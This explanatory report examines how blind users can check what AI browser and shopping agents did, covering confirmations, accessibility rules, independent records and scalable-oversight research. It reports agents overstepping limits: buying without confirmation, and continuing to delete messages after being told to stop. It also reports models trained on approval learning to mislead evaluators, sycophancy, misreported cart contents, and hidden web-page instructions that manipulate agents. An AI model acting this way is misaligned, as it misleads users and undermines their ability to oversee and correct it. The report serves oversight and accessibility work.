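The checker should quote the exact words that support its verdict and name the page they came from. Ordinary software can then search that page for the quotation and reject it if it isn't there. The page name matters because a genuine quotation can still be misleading. For example, "1 item, $34.90" might come from the cart instead of a completed order.

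A checker also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell". The models in Sun and colleagues' test had to choose between success and failure, although 6% to 9% of a model's verdicts changed when it was run again on the same records with some randomness in its output. A product could answer "cannot tell" whenever two checkers disagree. By the estimate above, they would disagree on about one run in seven, and when they agreed, their verdict would be right 94% to 97% of the time.

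For the frying pan, a useful result might be:

> Order page: "10-inch frying pan, quantity 1." Total: "$34.90." Seller: cannot tell, because the page doesn't name one.

The user can then check the seller and doesn't have to go through the whole order again.

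## Product documents and standards: confirmations and independent records

When an AI checker can't tell whether an order went through, the shop's own records can show whether it did. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) state that approving a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet doesn't confirm the order, and that buyers should look for the merchant's confirmation after checkout. Both steps are useful to a blind buyer because the approval comes before any money moves and the confirmation comes from a system the agent doesn't control.

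### When OpenAI's agents ask for approval

OpenAI based its early rules on how much harm an action could do and how easily the user could reverse it. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, its 2025 agent, Operator, needed the user's explicit confirmation for actions such as paying, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Sherwood News reported that Operator made consequential mistakes in 13 of 100 test tasks, including emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI said that its safeguards cut this rate by about 90%, which would leave roughly one such mistake in 77 tasks.

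The confirmations didn't always appear. Operator once bought eggs for a reporter without asking, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards, according to the NZ Herald. A sighted person watching the window might have seen the checkout page in time to step in, but a blind person who hears no question can't tell whether the agent has skipped the confirmation or is still comparing products.

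OpenAI's current agents stop at more points. In the cloud browser, permission to open a website doesn't include approval for actions there, so a user who has let the agent into a shop still has to approve the purchase. The desktop app asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users must do a few things themselves, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security news article from Xcelcor.

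| Action | What happens first |
|---|---|
| Opening a new website in the cloud browser | The agent asks, unless the user has chosen a looser setting |
| Signing in | The user checks the site's address, then approves a saved login or fills in a secure form |
| Sending sensitive information from the desktop app | The agent states what it will send, where and why, and asks |
| Making a booking or payment in the cloud browser | The agent asks for confirmation in the chat |
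| Paying with ChatGPT Wallet | The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check |
| Transferring money or changing a password | The user takes over and does it |

A sign-in approval lasts until the website ends the session. Someone who approves a Dot's sign-in to a shop's website on Monday may therefore not be notified when it returns on Thursday, unless it tries to buy something. Users can add their own Custom Rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A blind user might add a rule that the Dot cannot send a message until they have read the draft.

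When Anthropic and Google introduced browser agents in 2025, they chose similar points for the agent to pause for the user's confirmation. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome paused before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. Google planned for Gemini in Chrome to pause before making purchases, sending messages, or opening banking or medical sites.

### What the Wallet approval covers

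The Wallet approval lists much of what someone buying a frying pan needs to know, so a wrong item or an unexpected total should stand out. OpenAI's release notes don't list the delivery address among these details, or the individual seller's name when the merchant is a marketplace. The screen may show more than the notes mention. If it doesn't show the address, the user could approve an order that goes to an old address, so it is worth asking for the address in the chat before approving.

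OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. A fingerprint shows who approved the payment, but not whether that person listened to the total, and people tend to approve less carefully as they get more prompts. Face ID normally requires the user to look toward the phone, but Apple lets people who can't do this turn the requirement off.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. This record would help a user if a shop charged more than the approved total. It would help less if the user wanted a twelve-inch pan but approved a ten-inch one, because it would show that they had agreed to the purchase. Cardholders keep their protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a pan isn't defective because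 it is the wrong size for the buyer.

The record may also contain the agent's mistakes. If the Wallet gets its list of items from the agent's reading of the checkout page, a misread size will appear in both the approval and the record.

Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI extended the Wallet to US Plus subscribers on December 2. Constantin reports that the company expects people to eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $50 limit would cap the loss from buying the wrong pan, but it wouldn't make the error easier to notice. With no approval before each purchase, a blind buyer would have to rely much more on the records that arrive afterward.

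### Stops that depend on sight

Some of OpenAI's earlier safeguards assumed that the user was watching. On banking sites, Operator stopped working unless the user actively supervised its browser window. Its successor, which OpenAI has since retired, had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*.

An active window is poor evidence that a blind user is supervising an agent. Software can detect whether the window is open and active, but not whether the user is learning anything from it. A screen reader user could keep the agent's window active and hear almost nothing useful because the page is shown as images. The same user might supervise much more effectively from the shop's order page in another window, but the agent would stop because its own window was inactive.

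Requiring users to make bank transfers themselves is a better rule, if they can operate the page. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that when the reviewer tried to take over the cloud browser in August 2026, the interface sometimes froze and made this impossible. The feature didn't work at all for the reviewer in Safari on a Mac, which many VoiceOver users rely on. One reviewer's experience in August may not describe the product in December, but a blind user who has to take over needs a working connection and a page that the screen reader can read.

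OpenAI advises cloud browser users to check website addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots and confirmation requests. The addresses and the confirmation requests in the chat are text, but screenshots are images, and sign-in previews may be too. OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser doesn't mention screen readers, so blind users have to test whether a screen reader can read the previews.

For a bank transfer, the simplest solution is for the agent to put the payee, account number and amount into the chat, and for the user to enter them in the bank's own app or website instead of the agent's browser. The user should first compare the account number with the original invoice, since the agent may have misread it. The same approach works when a website blocks the agent. According to Constantin's article, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would stop agents from booking tickets, so a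 blind customer has to book United flights by hand or with someone's help.

Stopping an agent also takes several steps. To pause a Dot, the user opens its profile, then a menu of further options, and selects "Pause", according to Xcelcor. "Delete" is in the same menu. If pausing takes a screen reader user 12 seconds, an agent that acts every three seconds will take four more actions in that time. Typing "stop" in the chat may be quicker, but it only works if the model follows the instruction, and at least one agent has kept deleting messages after being told to stop.

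Dots also have an Activity view that lists current and past tasks, and selecting a task shows each step. In principle this suits a screen reader very well. Xcelcor compared the menu names with OpenAI's help pages but didn't try the menus on an account, so its instructions aren't evidence that the controls work with speech or braille.

A maker could answer most of these questions by running a short test and publishing the results. A tester would turn the display off and use NVDA, JAWS or VoiceOver to notice an approval request, read everything in it, decline it, pause the agent and find the declined step in the log. The results should include how long each part took, since a stop button is of little use if it takes a minute to reach.

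### Two web accessibility rules

W3C, the body that sets web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Two of its rules bear directly on an agent's purchases and forms. Rule 3.3.4 covers web pages that create a legal commitment, carry out a financial transaction, change or delete a person's stored data, or submit test answers. The website has to meet at least one of three conditions:

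- The user can reverse the submission.
- The site checks the entries for input errors and lets the user correct them.
- The user can review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final.

Because one condition is enough, a shop can satisfy the rule by allowing cancellations, without offering a review page. Cancellation helps only buyers who notice the mistake in time. Checking for errors protects even less against an agent's mistakes, because WCAG counts something as an input error only if the site won't accept it. The check would catch an empty postcode field, but not an order for the wrong pan or, if they were in the right format, the details that the Comet browser invented for an official form.

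The rule doesn't clearly cover an ordinary email either, unless the message creates a legal commitment. A stricter rule, 3.3.6, extends the same protection to every page where users submit information, but it belongs to WCAG's highest level, AAA, which laws seldom require.

Rule 4.1.3 concerns status messages, such as "Added to cart", "Searching" or "Three fields are missing". Developers must code them so a screen reader can announce them without moving the keyboard focus, often by giving the message the role "status" or "alert". The rule doesn't apply when the site loads a whole new page, as many shops do after checkout, because the screen reader will normally start reading that page anyway.

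### When the agent meets the review page

Both rules belong to level AA of WCAG. WCAG has no legal force of its own, but accessibility laws usually adopt that level. In the European Union, the European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops since June 2025, and companies generally show that they comply by meeting a technical standard that incorporates WCAG. The shop is responsible for making its checkout accessible.

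A blind buyer may hear nothing about an order even if the shop follows both rules. Suppose the review page lists the pan, seller, price and address, and the message "Order placed" has the correct role. If the agent is working in a remote browser, none of this may reach the buyer's screen reader. The buyer may also miss it in a local browser, because screen readers usually don't announce changes in background tabs. The shop has provided an opportunity to review the order, but the agent has used it in the buyer's place, and neither rule requires the agent to pass on what it found.

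ChatGPT's own interface on the web is web content, and approving a payment there causes a financial transaction. On a plain reading, rule 3.3.4 therefore covers the approval screen, and rule 4.1.3 covers messages such as "Working" or "Waiting for your approval". The rules would make the approval accessible, but they don't require it to contain everything on the shop's review page, so the maker could comply with both and still leave out the address.

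W3C's older User Agent Accessibility Guidelines fit this gap better. They cover browsers and other programs that present web content to people. WCAG defines such a program as any software that retrieves and presents web content for users, which is a fair description of a GUI agent. The guidelines would be a natural place to require agents to pass on review pages and status messages. However, the latest version, from 2015, is a W3C note rather than a full standard, and it predates today's agents by a decade.

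### Standards work on agents

W3C is considering a working group for the agentic web, meaning websites that AI agents use on people's behalf. According to *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026), the proposed charter names two accessibility groups for the working group to coordinate with. Accessible Platform Architectures reviews the accessibility of new web technologies. The other group maintains ARIA, the code that gives status messages and custom controls their roles.

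Flanagan, who usually writes about digital identity, took up the subject after a conversation at W3C's annual meeting in Dublin in October. She thinks improving websites for agents could help blind people, harm them, or have little effect on them. She worries that standards groups may notice the consequences only after the main technical decisions have become hard to change.

Naming two groups for coordination gives accessibility specialists a way to join the discussion, but it doesn't guarantee a rule about what agents must tell their users. The working group could help blind users a great deal by specifying how an agent gives them the shop's review page in its original words. A website might mark the item, total, address and cancellation deadline as details an agent must present to the user before submitting the order.

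MCP Apps are interfaces inside AI assistants. Phillip Lamb, who argued that language models suit blind users well, filed an early issue with the MCP Apps project asking for better semantic information in responses for blind people. *The Human Agent* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that the editor of the foundation's blog, whose sister is legally blind, hoped services could use MCP Apps to offer blind people an interface of their own.

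AAIF presents the request as Lamb's own, although he works with the American Council of the Blind on AI projects. The developer Liad Yosef later agreed to collaborate with him on an article. Blind users can rely on the requested change only once the project adopts it and services implement it. AAIF warns that developers could repeat the history of graphical interfaces by building for sight first and adding accessibility later.

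### Records that the agent didn't write

Until agents are required to relay a website's own words, users can get those words from an independent record. Each type of record helps users check different things, and none covers a whole task.

| Record | Who writes it | What it proves | What it leaves out | Time left to undo the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order email | The shop | The shop received an order for these items | Options that the agent passed over; later cancellations | Until dispatch, then the return period |
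| Bank alert | The card issuer or bank | A business requested this amount | The items and the address | Depends on the shop, or on a dispute |
| Reference number | The office that received the form | A submission arrived | All the answers | Until a deadline or a decision, if the office allows changes |
| Copy of the submitted form | The same office | The answers that arrived | Whether they are true | The same |
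| Message in the sent folder | The email service | The text, recipients and attachments | Whether anyone received or read it | Seconds, or not at all |

### A purchase

The shop's confirmation email for the frying pan should list the item, quantity, total and delivery address, which the buyer can compare with what they asked for. If the agent also accepted a membership while ordering, the buyer may get a separate email about it or none.

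A shop might email a confirmation for the pan at 10:00 and cancel the order at 11:00. Constantin notes that fraud systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud, which leads to declined payments and canceled orders. If the user needs something by a certain date, such as a suitcase for a trip, it makes sense to check the order page again the next day.

If no confirmation email arrives, the user should check the spam folder, their account with the shop and their bank's pending payments before asking the agent to try again. A late email is much more likely than a missing one to lead to a duplicate order, because the first order went through and the user has no reason yet to cancel it.

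The bank's alert is an independent record because the bank had no part in choosing the pan. An alert for $34.90, the total the user approved, rules out most surprises in the price. But it won't show that the user was sent a pan in the wrong size at the same price, or signed up for a free trial that will cost $15 a month from January. Many people have to turn these alerts on, and some banks send them only for charges above a certain amount.

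When a user buys something with ChatGPT Wallet, the payment network issues a substitute card number, so the last four digits on the shop's receipt may not match the user's card. A blind buyer who checks receipts by those digits could mistake a genuine receipt for a fraudulent one. It is better to compare the amount, date and merchant's name.

The parcel is another record, which a blind person can examine by touch. With a ruler that has raised markings, they can find out in a few seconds that a pan is too small. Buyers in the EU have time to check, because they can usually return goods ordered online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, traders there have also had to offer an online function for withdrawing from a contract and acknowledge its use, which gives the buyer an independent record of the return. The United States has no general federal right to return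 an online purchase, so returns depend on the shop's policy.

A return period lowers the loss from a mistake, which is L in the rule q × d × L > c. Suppose the $34.90 pan costs $7 to send back and the return takes 20 minutes, worth $6.67 at $20 an hour. The loss falls from $34.90 to about $14, so fewer checks are worth making before the purchase. The EU's right of withdrawal doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so a mistake in one of those bookings may cost the user the whole price as soon as the agent pays.

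An agent can help with the return. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user then needs to check the refund as they did the purchase, by looking for the shop's acknowledgment and, some days later, the money.

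### An official form

When an agent submits an application for a disability parking permit, the office's website may return a reference number. The number is good evidence that the application arrived, and the user can quote it on the phone, but it is not evidence that the answers are right. If Comet had submitted the form with the invented data, the website could still have issued a valid number.

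The user therefore needs a copy of the answers, preferably one that the office produces after submission, because it shows what the office received. A copy that the agent saves before pressing Submit shows only a draft, and the agent may have changed a field afterward or failed to submit the form.

Suppose the form has 40 fields and each question and answer together come to six words. Hearing all 240 words takes 48 seconds at 300 words a minute and 96 seconds at 150, a small effort for a document with legal consequences. Checking the copy takes much longer if the office provides it as a scanned image or a badly coded PDF. In that case the user can often read the answers by signing in to the office's website, or phone the office and ask to have them read back.

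Even an accurate copy may leave out the attachments. If an agent uploads a gas bill instead of a medical certificate, the confirmation might list only "document1.pdf". The user can catch the mistake by opening the uploaded file on the office's website, if the site allows it, or by giving files clear names before the agent starts.

The time a user has to correct a mistake varies widely. Some offices accept changes until a deadline, some until a caseworker opens the application, and some require a new application. A user who corrects a false statement has still made it. The best time to check an official form is therefore before submitting it. The office's email afterward is proof of receipt.

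### A message

The sent folder is very good evidence of what an agent wrote in the user's name. It gives the exact text, recipients, time and any attachments in a form that screen readers handle well. It doesn't show that the message arrived. If the address doesn't exist, a mail server will usually send an error notice, but if the address belongs to the wrong person, the user will get no notice unless that person replies.

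Gmail lets users undo sending an email for five seconds by default and 30 at most. A screen reader takes 16 seconds to read an 80-word email aloud at 300 words a minute and 32 seconds at 150, and the user has to find the email first. The "Undo" button also appears in the browser that sent the message, which may be a remote browser used by the agent. Apple's Messages app lets users unsend a text for two minutes, which is long enough to hear a short one, but they can't unsend it if they find an error later.

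The user can avoid this problem by having the agent leave the message in the Drafts folder, then sending it themselves from their own email program. If the user is busy, the agent can schedule the message for the next morning instead. An hour's delay protects the user better than any undo button, as long as they read the message in that hour.

### When the agent can read the mailbox

Many people connect an agent to their email. When the shop's confirmation arrives, the easiest thing for a blind user is to ask the agent to read it out, but this again leaves the user with only the agent's account of what the shop wrote.

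Whether an agent can catch its own mistake by reading the confirmation email depends on what went wrong. If it misread a cluttered checkout page, a plain email that says "12-inch frying pan" gives it another chance to read the size correctly. The email is less likely to help if the agent misunderstood the request, because an agent that believes the user wanted twelve inches will report that the order is correct. If hidden instructions on a web page have manipulated the agent, its reading of the email is not evidence of what it ordered. OpenAI's defenses against such instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, according to a company statement quoted by Xcelcor.

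The rule for when a check is worthwhile shows the difference. The figures below are again invented, and assume that 2% of purchases reported as done are wrong and that the user's time is worth $20 an hour.

| Who reads the order email | Time | Errors found | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, when it usually notices its own mistake | 10 s | 40% | $7 |
| The agent, when it usually repeats its mistake | 10 s | 10% | $28 |
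| The user, with a screen reader | 30 s | 60% | $14 |

If the agent usually notices its own mistakes, the agent's reading of the email is good enough for small purchases, and reading it directly is worth the extra 20 seconds only above about $28. If the agent usually repeats its mistakes, users do better to read the email directly whenever a check is worth making. Users seldom know which kind of agent they have, so they have reason to read the email themselves for anything they would mind losing.

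The agent can still do the tedious work of finding the email and opening it in the user's own mail program, where the screen reader can read the shop's words. The user should also check the sender's address, since anyone can write an email that looks like an order confirmation. The user can avoid that problem by opening the shop's website from a saved bookmark and looking at the order there.

An agent that can change the mailbox may make a record harder to find. Sherwood News reported that one of Operator's mistakes in OpenAI's tests was removing email labels in bulk. An agent that tidies an inbox could similarly archive the order email before the user hears it. Giving the agent read-only access prevents this, where the email service allows it.

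It is also sensible to keep one source of evidence that the agent can't access, such as the bank's telephone line, or bank alerts sent by text message or through the bank's app to a phone the agent can't use. These sources give only the amount and the merchant, but a user who hears of a $104.70 charge for a $34.90 pan has good reason to check the shop's email to see whether the agent bought three.

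## Experiments on supervising AI work that people cannot inspect

When a blind buyer has an agent read out the order email, all the evidence about the agent's work comes from the agent. A manager who has had an AI write 50,000 lines of code is in a similar position. Reading the code would take weeks, so the manager relies on the AI's summary and on tests that the AI may have written itself.

Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the problem of supervising AI work that people cannot inspect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two common definitions: making good use of limited human oversight when training AI (from 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (from 2022). The paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using the proposed methods in production, so the evidence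 comes mainly from experiments.

In many of these experiments, researchers hide evidence from people who could otherwise inspect it, then test whether they can still judge the work correctly. Sighted participants must then rely on reports, much as a blind user does when a remote browser sends only images.

### Judging a story without reading it

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, came closest to a blind user's situation. They asked people about science-fiction stories that only the AI could read:

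1. The judge, a person who hasn't seen the story, gets a question about it and two possible answers, one of them right.
2. Two copies of an AI model read the story, and each argues for a different answer.
3. They argue for three rounds, using at most 900 words in total, and can quote from the story.
4. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match.
5. The judge reads the debate and picks an answer.

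For comparison, some judges dealt with a single AI "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position. This applies to a blind user with one agent.

The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer. The 2023 figures come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which introduced the hidden-text design for these stories.

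| Help for the judge | Human advisers, 2023 | AI advisers, 2023 | AI advisers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| One consultant | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 84% | 78% | 88% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% or better, so the 2024 debates closed most of the gap between them and judges who couldn't. Letting the judges question the debaters didn't help. A year earlier, AI debate hadn't helped judges at all, probably because the debaters were weaker.

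The 78% figure for consultants averages cases where the consultant was right and cases where it was wrong. A user who wants to catch an agent's errors needs to know how often people reject a wrong adviser. In the 2023 experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, so the judges caught 60% of the false answers, the same share as in the earlier example of a three-minute check. The judges also had more reason to be suspicious than a user whose agent is nearly always right.

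Khan and colleagues then made the AI models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when two such models debated, but less accurate when they heard only one. An opponent can expose a persuasive falsehood, but a user with a single agent has no such opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that, as training went on, debaters cited more evidence, while models that argued alone cited less and mostly repeated quotations they had already used.

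### Mixed results since 2024

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares its results with earlier ones and tentatively suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. It summarizes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate brought little benefit, and sometimes lowered accuracy, when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This suggestion is encouraging for blind users, whose problem is often missing information.

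Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments that exploited common biases. Judges explained 196 of their verdicts on these debates in writing, and 62% of those verdicts favored the debater who exploited biases. Accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

Supervision also gets harder as the gap in ability between the AI and its supervisor widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025 and found that debate worked best of the four at a given gap, but success fell in all of them as the supervised system became stronger.

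### Verified quotations from a web page

A full debate about a frying pan would rarely be worth hearing, because 900 words at 300 words a minute take three minutes, as long as the screen reader check the debate would replace. The quotation tool is much more promising. Judges found it useful, and 81% of those who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues also gave AI judges only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because it was easier to lie without quoting. An agent could therefore read out the shop's words first and give its own explanation only on request.

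Software could check an agent's quotations from a web page the same way it checks an AI checker's, by searching for them in text saved from the accessibility tree. Some correctly quoted prices would fail this test, for example if the shop codes "$34" and "90" as separate elements or puts the price in an image. The test would also pass some misleading prices, such as an old one that the shop has crossed out on the screen but left in the text.

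The user also needs to know which words the software has verified. Khan and colleagues' AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. A separate voice could mark verified text in speech, and a symbol at the start of the line could mark it in braille. These markers would not protect the user if the agent could produce them itself.

Genuine quotations can also mislead by what they leave out. Khan and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts in the consultant condition and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. The judge couldn't tell whether contrary evidence was missing from the story or only from the consultant's account.

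Suppose an agent chooses a twelve-inch pan whose description says "fits 10-inch burners". The agent could quote "10-inch" as the pan's size, and the software would confirm that the words are on the page. To prevent this, the software could copy the same complete fields after every order, such as "Size: 12 inches", and report any it couldn't find, instead of letting the agent choose what to quote.

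It is also hard to prove with quotations that something didn't happen. A line from an order page can't show that the agent didn't accept a trial membership elsewhere. Of the errors judges made in the debates, 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

To check an agent's answer, a user may need to know how the agent reached a page as well as what the page says. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that had to find an apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. It could have quoted a real rent from a real listing in the wrong city. The paper's tool for checking web agents, also called HANSEL, picks out the few pages that the answer depended on and opens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In the 96 tasks studied, agents took about 12 steps on average, and only a quarter of the steps contained relevant evidence.

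HANSEL shows these pages in a grid or one after another and marks the evidence in red. A version for screen readers could give each page a heading, list the search terms and filters as text below it, and move the keyboard focus to the evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends screenshots or short video replays as evidence, which would give a blind user more images to interpret.

### Training on approval

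Companies often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained this way may learn to win approval rather than to be right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on questions about texts and on programming tasks. After training, the models were better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were right. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) summarizes the main result as a 9.4-point rise in performance as people judged it and a 1.8-point fall in actual performance.

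*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar side effects. Approval training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. A quotation check would not catch paltering, because the statements themselves are true.

Training a model on human approval can also make it agree too readily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which it praised a user who felt like a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this tendency as agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals. If the agent bought a twelve-inch pan, the question "So you got the ten-inch one?" reveals such a belief, whereas "What size does the order page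 give?" does not.

Training on blind users' ratings could reward false reports of completion especially strongly. Users would approve a false "done" unless they noticed the error. With the earlier illustrative detection rates of 60% and 95%, the blind user would approve it 40% of the time and the sighted user 5% of the time. If 20% of users would approve an honest "I couldn't finish this", training would favor the false report when it used the blind user's ratings and the honest one when it used the sighted user's.

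Developers can avoid this by rewarding the result itself. When *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* repeated its training with rewards for correct answers only, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. But on the questions about texts, their explanations were unconvincing and evaluators were often unsure. An agent that has learned only to shop correctly may likewise give a poor account of what it bought. Developers would also have to reward accurate reports, for example by having a program check the agent's report of "one pan in the cart" against the cart's contents.

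### What sighted supervisors miss

In the earlier example, a sighted user catches 95% of errors with a five-second glance. Experiments with real agents suggest that sighted people often need minutes and still miss many errors, at least when the answer isn't all on one page.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that shows a log of its steps beside a live view of the browser. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company gave it tasks such as putting a pizza in a shopping cart. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, although the cart was visible in the browser and held only two. A blind user might have made the same mistake because they could not access the cart.

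In the third study, another 12 people judged an agent's finished answers to questions such as what a family would save with annual passes. Half the answers were wrong. Participants used either the ordinary log with screenshots or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new interface raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones.

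Participants who accepted wrong answers were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without it). Its check marks were based on the agent's own account, so it could show a requirement as met when it wasn't.

The table compares these results with two other experiments. For the last three rows, people had to notice the error and correct it.

| What people checked | What they had to work with | Errors caught |
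|---|---|---|
| A web agent's answers | Log and screenshots | 54% |
| A web agent's answers | Log, screenshots, and lists of requirements and assumptions | 54% |
| A web agent's answers | Log and links to sources | 61% |
| A web agent's answers | Log and HANSEL's live pages | 68% |
| Code with a hidden fault | The code, a way to run it, and basic tests | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues had 14 participants, so the difference between 61% and 68% is two answers and could easily be chance. People who reached the right answer did so faster with HANSEL, taking 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 using source links.

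Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and an hour is worth $20. By the earlier rule, a 168-second check that catches 61% of errors is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $77. The threshold for the five-second glance was $1.46. If a blind user caught the same share of errors but took 2.28 times as long, the ratio in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' tests of everyday tasks, the threshold would be about $175. The blind user would still be at a disadvantage, but their threshold would be 2.28 times the sighted user's, instead of 57 times as in the earlier comparison.

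Sighted people still have an advantage in checking facts they can see at a glance, such as the number of items in a cart. None of these experiments had blind and sighted people look for the same agent's errors, so the ratio between their detection rates is unknown. The researchers also asked participants to check for errors, so people at home would probably catch fewer.

### Watching the agent

Sighted users can also watch an agent while it works, but they tend to focus on the same parts of the screen as the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. The websites contained "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they might not want, such as pre-ticked boxes.

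The paper's text says that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people fell for fewer of these manipulative designs when supervising, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, a tie in four and a worse result in two. Much of the improvement may come from Operator, which avoided many of the designs itself and paused to ask about some others. Participants were less likely to notice a manipulative design when they supervised, reporting no awareness of it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

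One participant said that after the agent had clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." So even a sighted shopper might have missed the other flavors of sparkling water. Participants wanted the agent to stop and let them choose between products, and one asked for the "top 3 choices". Blind shoppers in the study by Shin and colleagues wanted to hear roughly the same thing.

The way an agent involves its user may affect how often the agent makes mistakes more than how often the user catches them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centered on a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. To step in, people also had to recognize that they needed to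 make a decision.

Sight does little to help people notice that an assistant's report has been falsified. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with assistants they had secretly tampered with. In one task, the assistant inflated a price to steer the user toward another seller. Only 8.6% of participants who saw a general disclaimer at the start noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who were interrupted by an alert at a suspicious moment.

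The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. Still, most people missed the tampering whichever warning they got, although about three quarters had said beforehand that they often check AI output. Someone who reads only the assistant's message gets the same false price whether they see or hear it.

People pay more attention after a visible failure, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent. Some of its code contained faults that the basic tests didn't reveal. Right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one faultless task came between the obvious failure and the hidden fault, they fixed 1 of 11. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

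Feedback may work better than a single scare. Between the two rounds, participants learned how their first solutions had turned out. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, though practice could explain part of the gain. A blind user could get similar feedback by asking a sighted friend to check a few past orders, including some that seemed fine.

### Where the parallel breaks down

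The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked only access to the story, which the paper lists as a limitation. A future AI might also reason better than its judge, who could then fail to follow the work even after reading everything. For a blind buyer, missing access is often the whole problem, so the experiment is a better model of the buyer than of the manager with 50,000 lines of code.

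*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine what overseeing agents requires. A summary from the Social Science Research Council lists four requirements: knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, controlling it, and intervening in time. The buyer usually knows what a correct order looks like but can't easily observe the order, while the manager can open every file but may not recognize a fault.

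Dissanayake and colleagues' results illustrate the second problem. All their participants could read the code, but beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%. The groups had only six and seven people, so the exact figures mean little. A beginner would gain little from a helper with equally little training, whereas almost any sighted person can tell a blind buyer whether the cart holds one pan or three.

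Checking a purchase also doesn't have to get harder as AI improves. A more capable agent can write code that is harder to judge, but the shop's email is as easy to read as before. This holds only for simple tasks. If an agent spends 40 minutes comparing hotels, neither a blind nor a sighted user can check the result from one email.

The two cases also differ when a decision depends on preferences. The buyer knows which flavor of sparkling water they want and only needs to be told that there is a choice, which a monitoring system could do. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important decisions an agent never mentioned and point to the evidence for them.

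Only some solutions for blind users would also help other people, although Hu and colleagues imply a wider benefit by calling assistive tasks a stress test for agents in general.

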